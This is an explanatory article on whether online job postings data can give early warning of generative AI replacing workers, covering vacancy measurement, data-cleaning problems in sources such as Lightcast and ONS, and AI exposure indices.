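# Job postings data as an early warning of AI replacing workers

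## What a job posting measures and why it could give early warning

A job posting is an advertisement for a job, usually online. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and central banks have searched postings for early signs that generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) is replacing workers. This is called labour substitution, which means using AI for work that an employer would otherwise have paid people to do. An employer who expects to need fewer people can stop advertising immediately, but the payroll shrinks only as people leave. If firms respond to AI in that way, ads should fall some months before employment does, giving governments, colleges and workers time to react. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened since 2022, even when they use the same database of ads.

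### Postings and vacancies

A vacancy is a position that an employer is actively trying to fill, whether or not it is advertised. Official statisticians count vacancies by asking employers. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics surveys roughly 6,100 businesses each month, asking only how many vacancies they had on a given date for which they were actively seeking outside recruits. The US equivalent is the "job opening", which must meet three conditions under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions*: a specific position exists and has work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is recruiting from outside the establishment. Word of mouth counts as recruiting, but a position open only to internal transfers is not counted as an opening.

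Job postings data count ads, which match vacancies only loosely. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, explains that one ad can cover several openings, an employer can list one opening in several places, an ad can stay online after someone has taken the job, and some jobs never appear online at all. Some ads are also ghost postings, for jobs the employer does not currently intend to fill. The Office for National Statistics reported that surveyed vacancies in February 2021 were 31% below their level a year earlier, while ads on the job search site Adzuna were down only 20%. Part of the difference came from smaller companies, which are less likely to advertise.

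A postings series can measure either a flow, the new ads that first appear in a given period, or a stock, all the ads live on a given day. The Indeed Hiring Lab publishes both and counts an ad as new for its first seven days on the site. In a steady market, the stock is roughly the flow multiplied by the time an ad stays up. A firm that places 40 new ads a month and leaves each one up for six weeks has about 60 live. If it cuts new ads by 8% but leaves each one up about four days longer, it still has about 60 live, and anyone who tracks only the stock will miss the cut. Survey vacancies are also a stock, so comparing them with new postings requires converting one to the other. *Developing experimental estimates of regional skill demand* (Garasto, Djumalieva and colleagues, 2021) estimates the vacancy stock from the flow of British online ads. Jobs and Skills Australia (2025), a government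 agency, instead models a flow, the total number of new vacancies that arise in a quarter.

Job sites and data companies produce most of the postings data. Academic studies often rely on Lightcast, whose database covers nearly all US online job ads. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026), for example, uses it to study the hiring of programmers. Policymakers read postings alongside the official surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes Indeed's indices for seven countries on its data site, FRED, as *Job Postings on Indeed*. In Britain, the Treasury and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, use the official vacancy figures.

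### Why AI may lower or raise demand for an occupation

AI that can do part of a job does not necessarily reduce the number of people an employer wants in that job. Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, in which a firm compares the cost of giving each task to a person or a machine and picks the cheaper. The firm still needs every task done. A carmaker, for example, needs the brakes fitted as well as the chassis welded. As AI improves or gets cheaper, the firm gives more tasks to machines.

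Suppose a market report takes an analyst ten hours and AI takes over two of them. If the firm sells as many reports as before, it needs 20% fewer analyst hours. If it cuts its prices and customers buy 25% more reports, it needs the same hours as before, and if they buy more than that, it has to hire. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. New tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, also add to the demand for workers. The worst case for workers is what economists call "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly better than the person. The firm still gives the task to the machine, but the productivity gain is too small to create much work elsewhere.

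The effect also depends on which tasks the AI takes over. If it takes the easy ones, the remaining job demands more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay tends to rise. If it supplies the expertise, more people can do the job, so pay tends to fall while employment may grow. In the first case, employers might post fewer ads with stricter requirements. In the second, they might post more ads at lower pay.

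Both effects can occur within one occupation. Westby and colleagues argue that junior software developers get narrower, more routine and more easily checked tasks, which AI was good at early on, while senior developers spend more of their time on design, review and coordination. AI could then make each junior developer more productive and still reduce the number a firm needs. A count of all software developer ads would partly hide this, because junior and senior ads could move in opposite directions. Westby and colleagues accept that, in the longer run, cheaper software may increase demand for it and open new ways into the profession.

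### Why a firm may stop advertising first

A firm that needs less labour can probably withdraw or rewrite a job ad more quickly and cheaply than it can reorganise teams or cut staff, and with less disruption to existing work. Westby and colleagues call vacancies a leading indicator for this reason. They do not test the argument directly, but evidence on hiring supports at least part of it.

The best precedent is the long decline of routine work, such as clerical and machine-operating jobs, during earlier waves of automation. In the late 1980s more than one in three American adults worked in a routine occupation; by 2014 about one in four did. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) followed workers into and out of these jobs. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they attributed the decline mainly to fewer people moving into routine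 work, above all people under 35. Changes in the rates at which people quit or lost such jobs accounted for very little of it.

Something similar seems to have happened to young workers since 2022. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) used US administrative records that link workers to their employers. It found that in the 20% of industry-and-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Human resources executives also report seeing AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The overall US layoff rate is consistent with this pattern. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reported that it was 1% a month in October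 2026, near its historic low.

All of this evidence, though, is about hires, not job ads. It makes it plausible that AI would lower employment through reduced hiring, but it does not establish that ads fall before hires do, or by a similar amount.

### From hires to employment

The link between hiring and employment is an accounting identity:

*employment next month = employment this month − leavers + hires*

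The numbers of people hired and leaving jobs each month are far larger than the net change in employment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), US employers hired 5.05 million people in July 2026 and 5.07 million left (3.2% of all employees), so employment fell by roughly 18,000.

Take a workforce of 1,000 that loses 3% of its people each month and replaces them, so that 30 leave and 30 join. The employer now cuts its ads by 8% for good, and hires fall in proportion, to 27.6 a month. In the first month employment drops by 2.4 people, which nobody would notice. As the workforce shrinks, 3% of it becomes a smaller number, so each month's loss is a little smaller than the last. After *t* months employment is

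*920 + 80 × 0.97^t*

which gives 987 after six months, 976 after a year (about 2.4% below the start) and 959 after two years. It settles at 920, where 3% of the workforce is again 27.6 people and hires match leavers. The full 8% drop was visible in the ads from the first month, when less than a thirtieth of the eventual job loss had taken place.

How early job ads give warning depends on turnover. In July 2026, about 1.6% of workers in US finance and insurance left their jobs, compared with 5.2% in hotels and restaurants. At those rates, the same 8% cut in hiring would lower employment after a year by 1.4% in finance and insurance and by 3.8% in hotels and restaurants. Ads should give the most notice in industries with low turnover, which include some of the white-collar industries that people worry about most.

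The length of the warning also depends on how quickly the employer wants to shrink. A firm that already knew it wanted 920 people could stop hiring and reach that number through ordinary departures in under three months. Its job ads would disappear during that time, then return at 92% of their old level. The drop would be large but brief, and would give only weeks of warning.

The hiring rate (hires divided by employment) can mislead because it can recover even when the number of hires does not. In the example, the rate falls from 3% to 2.76% and then returns to 3% as the workforce shrinks, although the firm never restores any of the lost hires. Tucker found this pattern in the US records, where the early-career hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because there were fewer young employees.

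The lead also depends on people leaving at a constant rate and employers filling a constant share of their ads. The table shows what happens to the same firm if either the rate or the share changes. The firm starts with 40 ads a month and fills 30 of them.

| What happens | Ads | Employment after a year | Employment in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm advertises and hires 8% less | −8% | −2.4% | −8% |
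| Firm lays off 80 people at once, then replaces leavers | −8% | −8% | −8% |
| Firm advertises as before but fills 69% of ads, not 75% | No change | −2.4% | −8% |
| Firm advertises 8% less but fills 82% of ads | −8% | No change | No change |
| Firm advertises and hires 8% less, but only 2.76% of workers leave each month | −8% | No change | No change |

If employers lay workers off, ads and employment fall at the same time, so the ads give no advance warning. If more ads go unfilled, employment falls just as it did in the original example, but the number of ads doesn't change, so there is again no warning. In the last two cases, ads fall but no jobs disappear.

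Job openings and hires don't always move together in the official figures. Between July 2025 and July 2026, job openings in the US information industry, which includes publishing and telecoms, fell from 157,000 to 96,000, while monthly hires fell only from 70,000 to 68,000. In finance and insurance, openings fell by only 6% while hires fell by 39%. The number of workers leaving jobs in that sector also fell, from 151,000 to 106,000, which offset most of the fall in hiring. These figures compare single months from a sample survey, and the latest ones were preliminary, so the exact sizes of the changes are unreliable. Still, gaps this wide make it hard to assume that an 8% fall in ads means an 8% fall in hires.

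### The tests of a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a data series that changes direction before an outcome does, reliably enough to forecast it. An early indicator may not be that reliable. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their findings on young workers as "early, descriptive indicators" and decline to call them causal estimates.

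One requirement for an early warning is that postings turn before employment does, and far enough ahead to make up for delays in publication. Official vacancy figures come out late. British figures appear six to seven weeks after the date they refer to. In the United States, the figures for October 2026 came out on December 1, three days before the employment report for November was due, so openings would have to lead employment by more than a month just to make up for the delay. Online ads have an advantage because job sites can count them daily.

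A useful warning must also produce few false alarms and few misses, which is difficult because job openings fluctuate so much. In US professional and business services, they fell by 23% between April and July 2026, from 1.47 million to 1.14 million, and then rose by 108,000 in October alone. Anyone who took an 8% fall as a sign of AI replacing workers would have raised the alarm that summer and might have withdrawn it by the winter. Older vacancy indices can be tested against many recessions, but generative AI has arrived only once. Researchers can add cases by comparing occupations and countries, but these went through the same pandemic and much the same rise in interest rates, so the cases are far from independent.

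The hardest requirement is to distinguish the effect of AI from weak hiring in general. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring of all kinds. A general slowdown can be mistaken for an effect of AI. SIEPR's brief reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI, but also by 0.85 points among the least exposed. To link a fall in postings to AI, researchers must therefore compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which requires a score of how much of each occupation's work AI can do. Even a gap between the two groups may have other causes. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, though not the sudden drop in hires when ChatGPT came out.

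## Choosing and cleaning the postings data

To compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, researchers need counts of ads by occupation that are consistent from 2021 to 2026. No supplier quite offers this. Suppliers look for ads in different places and merge duplicates by different rules, and several have changed their methods since ChatGPT came out. Some of those changes shifted the totals by almost as much as the effects researchers are trying to measure.

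### The main sources

Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass, uses software to copy ads from job boards and company websites and code each one by employer, place, occupation and skills. It has drawn on over 220,000 sites, past and present, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes a similar operation. Revelio also holds about 104 million US professional profiles, so it can compare ads with hires. LinkUp collects ads only from employers' own websites. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) buys ads from Textkernel, which scrapes about 90,000 job boards and recruitment pages. The official US count of openings comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS).

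| Source | What it counts | How it deals with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | New ads in a month, and "active" ads live at any time in the month | Merges ads with the same title, employer and place for 60 days |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | New and live ads on Indeed's own site | Avoids copies on other sites, though one opening can still have several ads |
| LinkUp | Ads on employers' own sites | Avoids most job-board copies by not collecting them |
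| Revelio Labs | Ads live at any time in the month | Merges ads for the same role, employer and city if their dates overlap and their wording is at least 80% similar |
| ONS | New ads and, until July 2025, live ads averaged over the Sundays in a month | Merges ads with similar text, nearby places and similar dates, and keeps the earliest |
| JOLTS | Openings on the last business day of the month | Has none to remove, because employers report openings and not ads |

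Using a single site avoids having to match copies of the same posting across sites, but an employer that moves its advertising from Indeed to LinkedIn then appears to have stopped hiring. The Indeed Hiring Lab describes its data as covering "the universe of firms", but the data can cover only firms that advertise on Indeed. LinkUp has a similar gap because it takes postings from employers' careers pages, which small employers may not have.

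A survey avoids most of the problems of counting ads. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its survey of job openings, JOLTS, by industry and not by occupation, so it doesn't show whether banks are looking for programmers or tellers. Many employers also don't respond. Revelio Labs, which sells a competing product, puts the recent response rate at about 35%.

### How the counting rules change the answer

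Suppose an employer advertises for a sales assistant all year without a break. Lightcast merges copies of an ad for 60 days and then starts again, so it could count six new ads over the year. ONS would count one, because it adds a new ad only if the job has been offline for more than two days. Revelio would show one active ad in each of the twelve months. None of these figures measures how many people the employer hired through the ad.

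The "active" count that Lightcast and Revelio publish combines a stock and a flow. It adds the ads already live at the start of the month to those that appeared during it, so an ad that stays up for three days counts as much as one that stays up for thirty. This is one reason Revelio's total is well above the JOLTS figure, which refers to a single day. Lightcast also assumes that an ad has expired after 60 days at most, so a hard-to-fill job can drop out of its active count while the employer is still looking.

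ONS made its count of live ads the headline measure and recommended it for comparisons with employment. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that ONS stopped publishing that count after its July 2025 release and now counts only new ads. This matters because the two counts produce different results. For the period when both existed, Henseke and colleagues estimated that an occupation 30 percentile points higher in AI exposure had 10.0% fewer live ads after ChatGPT, but 8.4% fewer new ones.

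### Which errors matter

A count of ads can be badly wrong and still give the right answer about AI. The number of ads in an occupation equals the number of openings multiplied by the number of ads per opening. When researchers compare exposed and less exposed occupations over time, it follows that, for small changes,

*relative change in ads ≈ relative change in openings + relative change in ads per opening*

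If Lightcast finds only 30% of construction openings, but finds 30% every year, the last term is zero and the missing openings do not affect the comparison. An error distorts the comparison when it changes after late 2022 by different amounts in the two groups. For example, if openings in exposed occupations fall by 8% while ads per opening rise by 5%, ads fall by only about 3%.

### Changes in the sites scraped

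The most awkward change for studies of ChatGPT came in January 2026, when Lightcast began to include US ads that it could not tie to a particular state and improved how it assigned ads to cities (Lightcast, 2026). It expected these changes to raise monthly national counts by about 5% from January 2023 onward. The increase begins just over a month after ChatGPT's release, so the data now have a step almost exactly where researchers making before-and-after comparisons are looking for an effect.

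The step would cancel out if it were the same size in every occupation, but it may not be, because ads without a state probably include many remote jobs. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations between AI exposure and the share of people working from home. If US remote jobs follow the same pattern, the revision added more ads to exposed occupations and would hide part of any fall. A study using the older data would then find a larger fall for the same months.

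The notice *Lightcast Postings (US)* attributes a rise in US volumes in June and July 2025 to Lightcast restoring one job board, adding several smaller ones and getting better at scraping company recruitment systems and Indeed, so employers had not necessarily advertised more. In August, a data fault at Lightcast forced the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a British trade body, to publish a reduced edition of its *Labour Market Tracker* (2025). Comparing countries is harder still. Lightcast's *Global Job Posting Start Month* lists expansions of its Australian coverage in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and dates consistent scraping in China only from January 2023.

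The British series has similar breaks. ONS reports that Textkernel closed nearly all ads from one site, CareerBuilder, in July 2023, which caused a steep fall in live ads that summer. Another large source supplied no new ads in the second half of 2023 but returned in January 2024, and a big new source followed in May. Part of the pre-ChatGPT baseline is also an estimate, because a scraping fault made many ads appear to expire early between April 2020 and December 2021. ONS replaced their end dates with ones based on how long ads stayed up at other times.

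Problems continued in 2026, when ONS cancelled its release of data to March because its supplier had trouble collecting ads from job sites, according to the page for ONS's *Labour Demand Volumes by Standard Occupation Classification (SOC2020), UK*. For June 2026, ONS suppressed 30% of the figures for individual occupations and areas, and Henseke and colleagues left that month out.

One check is to follow a fixed group of sites or employers. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses Lightcast data to track Texas firms that appeared throughout the period. It finds a fall in ads similar to the one in the full data, so newly added employers are unlikely to have produced the result. This check does not fully solve the problem, because better scraping of a firm's website can raise the number of ads found for a firm already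 in the data.

### Is Lightcast representative?

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes Lightcast as containing effectively every US job posted online. It also says the data match other sources by occupation and industry, citing Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). That study is weak evidence that the data still match, because it came out more than four years before ChatGPT and Lightcast has since changed its sources and occupation codes.

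Later checks are less favourable on the match by occupation, which matters most for a study of AI exposure. The OECD working paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The match was considerably better by region than by industry or occupation, and its quality varied between countries. A second OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, covered ten countries using data for 2019 to 2022. Both papers test the database more directly than a citation to Hershbein and Kahn does.

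Dodini and Smith report that the main gaps in the US data are in farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. Most of this work is manual or done in person, so the missing ads are mainly for jobs less exposed to AI. If builders and care providers gradually move their advertising online, ads for less exposed jobs will rise even when the number of openings does not. Exposed occupations will then appear to decline relative to less exposed ones, and the estimate will overstate substitution.

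Liu and Webber recognise that the mix of jobs advertised online changes over long periods, but they don't consider this a concern for a study that uses only data since 2022. The 2025 changes to Lightcast show that even data from a short period can be distorted. Liu and Webber do control for anything that affects all ads in a given month, which removes a uniform jump but not one concentrated in certain industries. Researchers can test how much coverage matters by dropping the poorly covered occupations and checking whether the result changes. They can also compare the growth of construction ads with that of construction openings in JOLTS, since an increase only in ads would suggest that employers are moving their advertising online.

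### Hires without ads and ads for several jobs

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) reports that Lightcast recorded an average of 3.3 million new US job ads a month between September 2019 and August 2025. That is well below the roughly 5 million hires in July 2026, and some ads lead to no hire. Although the periods differ, employers must be hiring many people without an online ad or hiring several through one ad, but the totals don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

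If hiring without ads became more common in exposed occupations, postings data would exaggerate how much AI is replacing workers. An employer that switches to referrals from its own staff advertises less but may hire just as many people. Online ads also lean towards junior work. Dodini and Smith found that fewer than half of firms' typical ads explicitly asked for more than two years' experience, and very few asked for more than five. Ads are therefore likely to be a better guide to the hiring of newcomers than of senior staff. Payroll records can serve as a check because they include people hired by any route.

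Single ads that cover several jobs usually bias the estimate the other way. If a call centre recruits 50 clerks through one ad and later recruits only 20 through another, a count of ads misses the 60% cut. Lightcast collects the number of openings where employers provide it, so researchers can compare results with and without this information.

Removing duplicate ads can also hide a fall in hiring. When an employer places the same ad in several towns, ONS cannot always tell whether the employer wants someone in each town or one person from any of them. It usually removes the extra ads as duplicates. If an employer goes from hiring in ten towns to hiring in two, its number of ads in the cleaned data may therefore stay the same.

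### Duplicates, permanent ads and ghost postings

Most of the ads that a scraper finds are copies. Lightcast removes up to 80%, and ONS found about two duplicates for every new ad it kept. At these rates, a small error in removing duplicates causes a larger error in the count. Removing 81% of ads instead of 80% would leave 19 in every 100 instead of 20, so the count would fall by 5% without any change in the job market.

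Lightcast also says that its fixed algorithm ensures it removes 80% of all ads, but the true share of duplicates can vary. In the British data, that share generally fell when demand was high and rose when it was low, although ONS reports that the relationship changed after the second quarter of 2023. If employers copy their ads more widely in a weak market and some copies remain after cleaning, the count will understate a fall in demand.

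Permanent ads, which employers keep posted to collect applications all year, can also make a fall in other ads look smaller. If they make up a quarter of all ads and never change, a 20% fall in the others lowers the total by only 15%. Researchers can check for this by counting each combination of employer, job title and place only once a year, or by excluding ads that keep reappearing.

Ghost postings are harder to measure, because an ad does not show whether the employer intends to hire. The gap between ads and surveyed vacancies is only a rough clue to their number. In August 2024, ONS counted 1.43 million live ads after removing duplicates, 66% more than the 860,000 vacancies that employers reported. Besides any ghost postings, the difference includes missed duplicates, ads for training courses and speculative ads meant to find local talent, while ads that each cover several posts make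 it smaller.

Changes in the gap between job postings and JOLTS openings may be more useful than its size. In figures compiled by the Economic Policy Institute, Indeed's index of US ads fell by 7% between November 2024 and November 2025, while JOLTS openings fell by 11%. A growing share of ghost postings would produce that pattern, but it could also be chance. In September 2025 alone, JOLTS openings rose by 6% while Indeed's index fell by 2%.

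If ghost postings are increasing in exposed occupations, they will hide some of the substitution of AI for workers. But employers who run short of money or lose patience may cut ghost ads first, which would look like a fall in demand for workers even though no real jobs had gone. A gap between ads and vacancies that widens for several quarters, and only in exposed industries, would be stronger evidence that ghost postings are distorting the data than a change in a single month.

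### Missing pay and wrong occupation codes

Revelio Labs found that only 37% of US job ads between January 2022 and August 2025 stated pay. Liu and Webber avoided studying pay because so many ads omit it. Missing pay does not affect the number of ads, but it weakens one test of whether AI is replacing workers, since falling demand for an occupation should eventually hold down the pay employers offer. If better-paying employers start to state pay, the average advertised wage rises even if no employer is offering more, and this can hide a real fall. The researcher should report how many ads state pay in each exposure group, and compare ads from the same employer for the same job title over time.

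Occupation codes are a more serious weakness, because an ad with the wrong code ends up in the wrong exposure group. ONS had three people code a random sample of 1,000 ads by hand. Its software agreed with at least one of them for 65% of ads at the most detailed level and 74% at a broader one. The software uses only the job title, which it matches to an official index by looking for similar groups of letters. It matched "General Dentist" to "General dealer", the nearest entry in the index, and this made "General Dentist" the most common title among "waste disposal and environmental services managers".

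Random errors of this kind make an AI effect look smaller. Suppose two groups of occupations start with the same number of ads, and ads in the exposed group then fall by 20% while the others do not change. If a quarter of the ads in each group really belong to the other, the measured falls are 15% and 5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. In general,

*measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)*

where *e* is the share of ads in the wrong group. The actual damage is probably less than the ONS error rates suggest, because many wrong codes are for similar jobs with similar exposure.

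Classification errors can also exaggerate the effect if job titles change. If an employer renames its copywriters "AI content leads", its ads may move into a different occupation, making demand for copywriters appear to fall. Hand-coding a sample of ads from before and after ChatGPT's release would show whether the accuracy of the classification has changed. Repeating the analysis with broader occupational groups is easier, but it will detect only moves between occupations in the same group.

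Lightcast recodes its entire history of postings every month, which keeps the series consistent but changes past figures. In April 2024, it replaced a classifier that it had described as over 80% accurate, and warned clients in its *HWOL Changelog* to expect shifts across occupations. Such revisions are one reason two studies of the same database can disagree, so any study that uses it should include the download date.

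Seniority raises a similar problem. Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, used Lightcast's "Junior", "Intermediate" and "Senior" labels. Lightcast infers these from job titles and descriptions by a private method, so readers cannot tell where it draws the line between junior and intermediate. The alternative is to use the years of experience stated in each ad, but this excludes ads that don't state any, which may well include many entry-level jobs.

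### Biases that AI itself creates

Generative AI may reduce the need for workers while also making it easier to advertise for them. The best evidence is an experiment on a large online marketplace for remote work, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025). *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft, describes the design. Between June 7 and July 20, 2023, the platform randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups as they began their first ad. One group wrote the ad as usual. The other could describe the job in a sentence or two and have AI write an editable first draft. About 75% of the second group accepted the offer, and the researchers followed each ad for 14 days.

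Wiles and Horton found that employers offered AI help with writing a job ad were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing the ad, but made no more hires in total. Each ad was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, according to *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, an account of the study from MIT Sloan, where Horton works. These figures are consistent with flat hiring, since 1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01.

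Wiles and Horton give two reasons. Many of the extra ads came from employers who were less intent on hiring, some of whom only wanted to see who would apply. The ads also became more generic. A request for a programmer with four years' experience in a certain language might become one for an experienced go-getter with a background in software. Jobseekers could previously treat a long, detailed ad as a sign that the employer was serious, but AI made all the ads about the same length. Wiles and Horton estimate that the cost to jobseekers per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

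The 19% figure should not be applied to the whole job market. On this platform, only 25% of first-time employers who began an ad published it, compared with 92% of those who had posted before, so there were many unfinished ads that AI could help complete. A company with a recruitment department would usually have published its ad without AI, so any increase in Lightcast's data is probably much smaller. Vaguer ads could still be a problem among established employers. Wiles says AI drafting tools now seem to be everywhere, but the evidence is anecdotal.

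Ads written with AI probably bias estimates of substitution downwards. If offices use AI to write ads more than building firms and restaurants do, the extra ads will be mostly for exposed occupations and will hide a fall in hiring. Researchers could check for this by comparing the text of ads within an occupation. In the experiment, ads from the group with access to AI were more similar to one another, so a similar change in the postings data could be a sign that AI has added to the number of ads.

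AI has also changed the applications employers receive. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied an online labour platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters, which came to account for 17% of the letters. They also cite LinkedIn's report of 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier. Anaïs Galdin said in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on Freelancer.com, another online labour platform, get around 60 applications within a few minutes. With so many well-written applications, the writing no longer helps an employer choose. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a market in which written applications had lost their value as a signal, and the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often.

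These studies do not measure the effect on the number of ads, which could rise or fall. An employer who quickly gets enough applicants may take the ad down the same day. The number of live ads would then fall even though the number of new ads did not, and a researcher who used the live count would overestimate substitution. An employer who cannot find the good applicants may instead advertise again, which adds ads without adding jobs, or stop advertising and ask staff for recommendations.

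AI can also put applicants off. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching. Employers who lose applicants this way may have to leave their ads up longer. Comparing new ads with live ones would help separate changes in how long ads stay up from changes in the number of jobs, but ONS data no longer allow this comparison for Britain.

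### How steady ads can hide a fall in hiring

The effect found by Wiles and Horton can reverse the result of a comparison between occupations. Take two occupations that each have 1,000 ads a month, of which 60% lead to a hire. In the occupation more exposed to AI, employers cut their serious ads by 10%, to 900, and make 540 hires. But because AI makes ads easy to draft, employers who are only testing the market post another 100 and hire nobody, which brings the total back to 1,000. In the less exposed occupation, a mild slowdown reduces both ads and hires by 5%.

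| | Ads before | Ads after | Share leading to a hire, before | Share leading to a hire, after | Hires before | Hires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 54% | 600 | 540 |
| Less exposed occupation | 1,000 | 950 | 60% | 60% | 600 | 570 |

Hires in the exposed occupation have fallen by about 5% relative to the other, but someone who saw only the ads would conclude that relative demand for it had grown by about 5%. Finding this mistake requires the number of hires. More data on ads would not help, because every ad in the table is real and correctly coded.

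There is little sign so far that hires per ad have changed in the US economy as a whole. Revelio Labs reported in August 2025 that openings and hiring had both fallen by roughly 30% since January 2022, in its own data and in JOLTS, so the ratio between them cannot have moved very far. But these figures are approximate. Hires per ad could still have dropped by several percent, and a larger drop in exposed occupations might not show up in the total.

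Revelio's profiles make it possible to calculate the ratio separately for each broad group of occupations. But the profiles cover about 65% of the US workforce, with too many office workers and too few manual ones, and people often update them months late. Revelio uses statistical models to correct for the skew and the delay, so its latest hiring figures are partly forecasts.

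## Choosing a measure of AI exposure

Researchers use scores called AI exposure indices to separate exposed occupations from less exposed ones. Of three widely used indices, one measures the human abilities that AI shares, another measures the tasks it could speed up, and the third measures the tasks people already use it for.

All three rely on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists about 19,000 tasks across roughly 1,000 occupations and rates the abilities each occupation needs. A review from the O\*NET centre names many other indices that rely on it, so a gap in the database can affect a lot of research. For example, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into AI systems. Researchers in other countries must also match US occupation codes to their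 own, and the match is often imperfect.

### The ability-based index

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built their index before ChatGPT existed. According to Brookings (2026), a US think tank, the index links ten applications of AI, including language modelling and image generation, to 52 human abilities, including written comprehension and manual dexterity. The links come from crowd-sourced judgements, which give each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is the average across abilities, with more weight on those it relies on most. A job that depended equally on two abilities, with exposures of 0.8 and 0.2, would score 0.5. The scores are then standardised so that zero means average exposure.

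The index dates from 2021, so changes in hiring after ChatGPT's release cannot have influenced it. However, the abilities a job requires are only a rough guide to how much of its work AI can do. A judge and a proofreader both need excellent written comprehension, but AI can probably take over much more of the proofreader's work. The index also covers kinds of AI that have little to do with chatbots. Felten and his co-authors later published a version for language modelling alone, which ranked telemarketers as the most exposed occupation.

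### The task ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks instead of abilities. They put each task into one of three categories:

- **Directly exposed:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **Exposed with added software:** a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could.
- **Not exposed:** neither would save that much time, or quality would suffer.

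Their preferred score, beta, gives half weight to tasks that need added software, because building and installing it requires further investment:

*beta = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share of tasks that need added software*

They also calculated a lower bound, alpha, which counts only the directly exposed tasks, and an upper bound, zeta, which counts both kinds in full. According to the human raters, the average occupation had an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46. More than half of the average beta therefore came from tasks for which a chatbot alone was not enough.

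The human raters were the researchers and people experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately, and its ratings matched the humans' about 66% of the time under the beta scoring. The humans mostly rated general activities without knowing which occupations the activities belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who confirms orders by email.

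### Observed exposure

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, published a score in 2026 that combines beta with records of what people do with Claude. This is an observed exposure score, meaning one that uses records of actual AI use as well as judgements of what AI could do. It takes four steps:

1. Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, either directly or with added software.
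2. Count a task as covered only if Claude's records show enough work-related use of it.
3. Give full weight to use that automates the task and half weight to use that assists a person.
4. Average the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

The resulting scores are much lower than beta. For computer and mathematical occupations, beta is 94% but observed exposure is only 33%. Some tasks with the highest possible beta, such as authorising drug refills, did not appear in the records. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Occupations that scored zero, including cooks and bartenders, employed 30% of workers.

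### One occupation, two scores

A hypothetical clinic administrator has ten tasks that take equal time. For simplicity, each use of AI either fully automates a task or only assists with it.

| Task | Rating | Points towards beta | Recorded AI use | Points towards observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate leaflets | Direct | 1 | Automates | 1 |
| Write letters to patients | Direct | 1 | Assists | 0.5 |
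| Summarise referral notes | Direct | 1 | Too little | 0 |
| Answer routine emails | Direct | 1 | Too little | 0 |
| Book appointments | Added software | 0.5 | Too little | 0 |
| Code records for billing | Added software | 0.5 | Too little | 0 |
| Check insurance claims | Added software | 0.5 | Too little | 0 |
| Order supplies | Added software | 0.5 | Too little | 0 |
| Greet patients | None | 0 | None | 0 |
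| Prepare treatment rooms | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| **Score (total ÷ 10)** | | **0.60** | | **0.15** |

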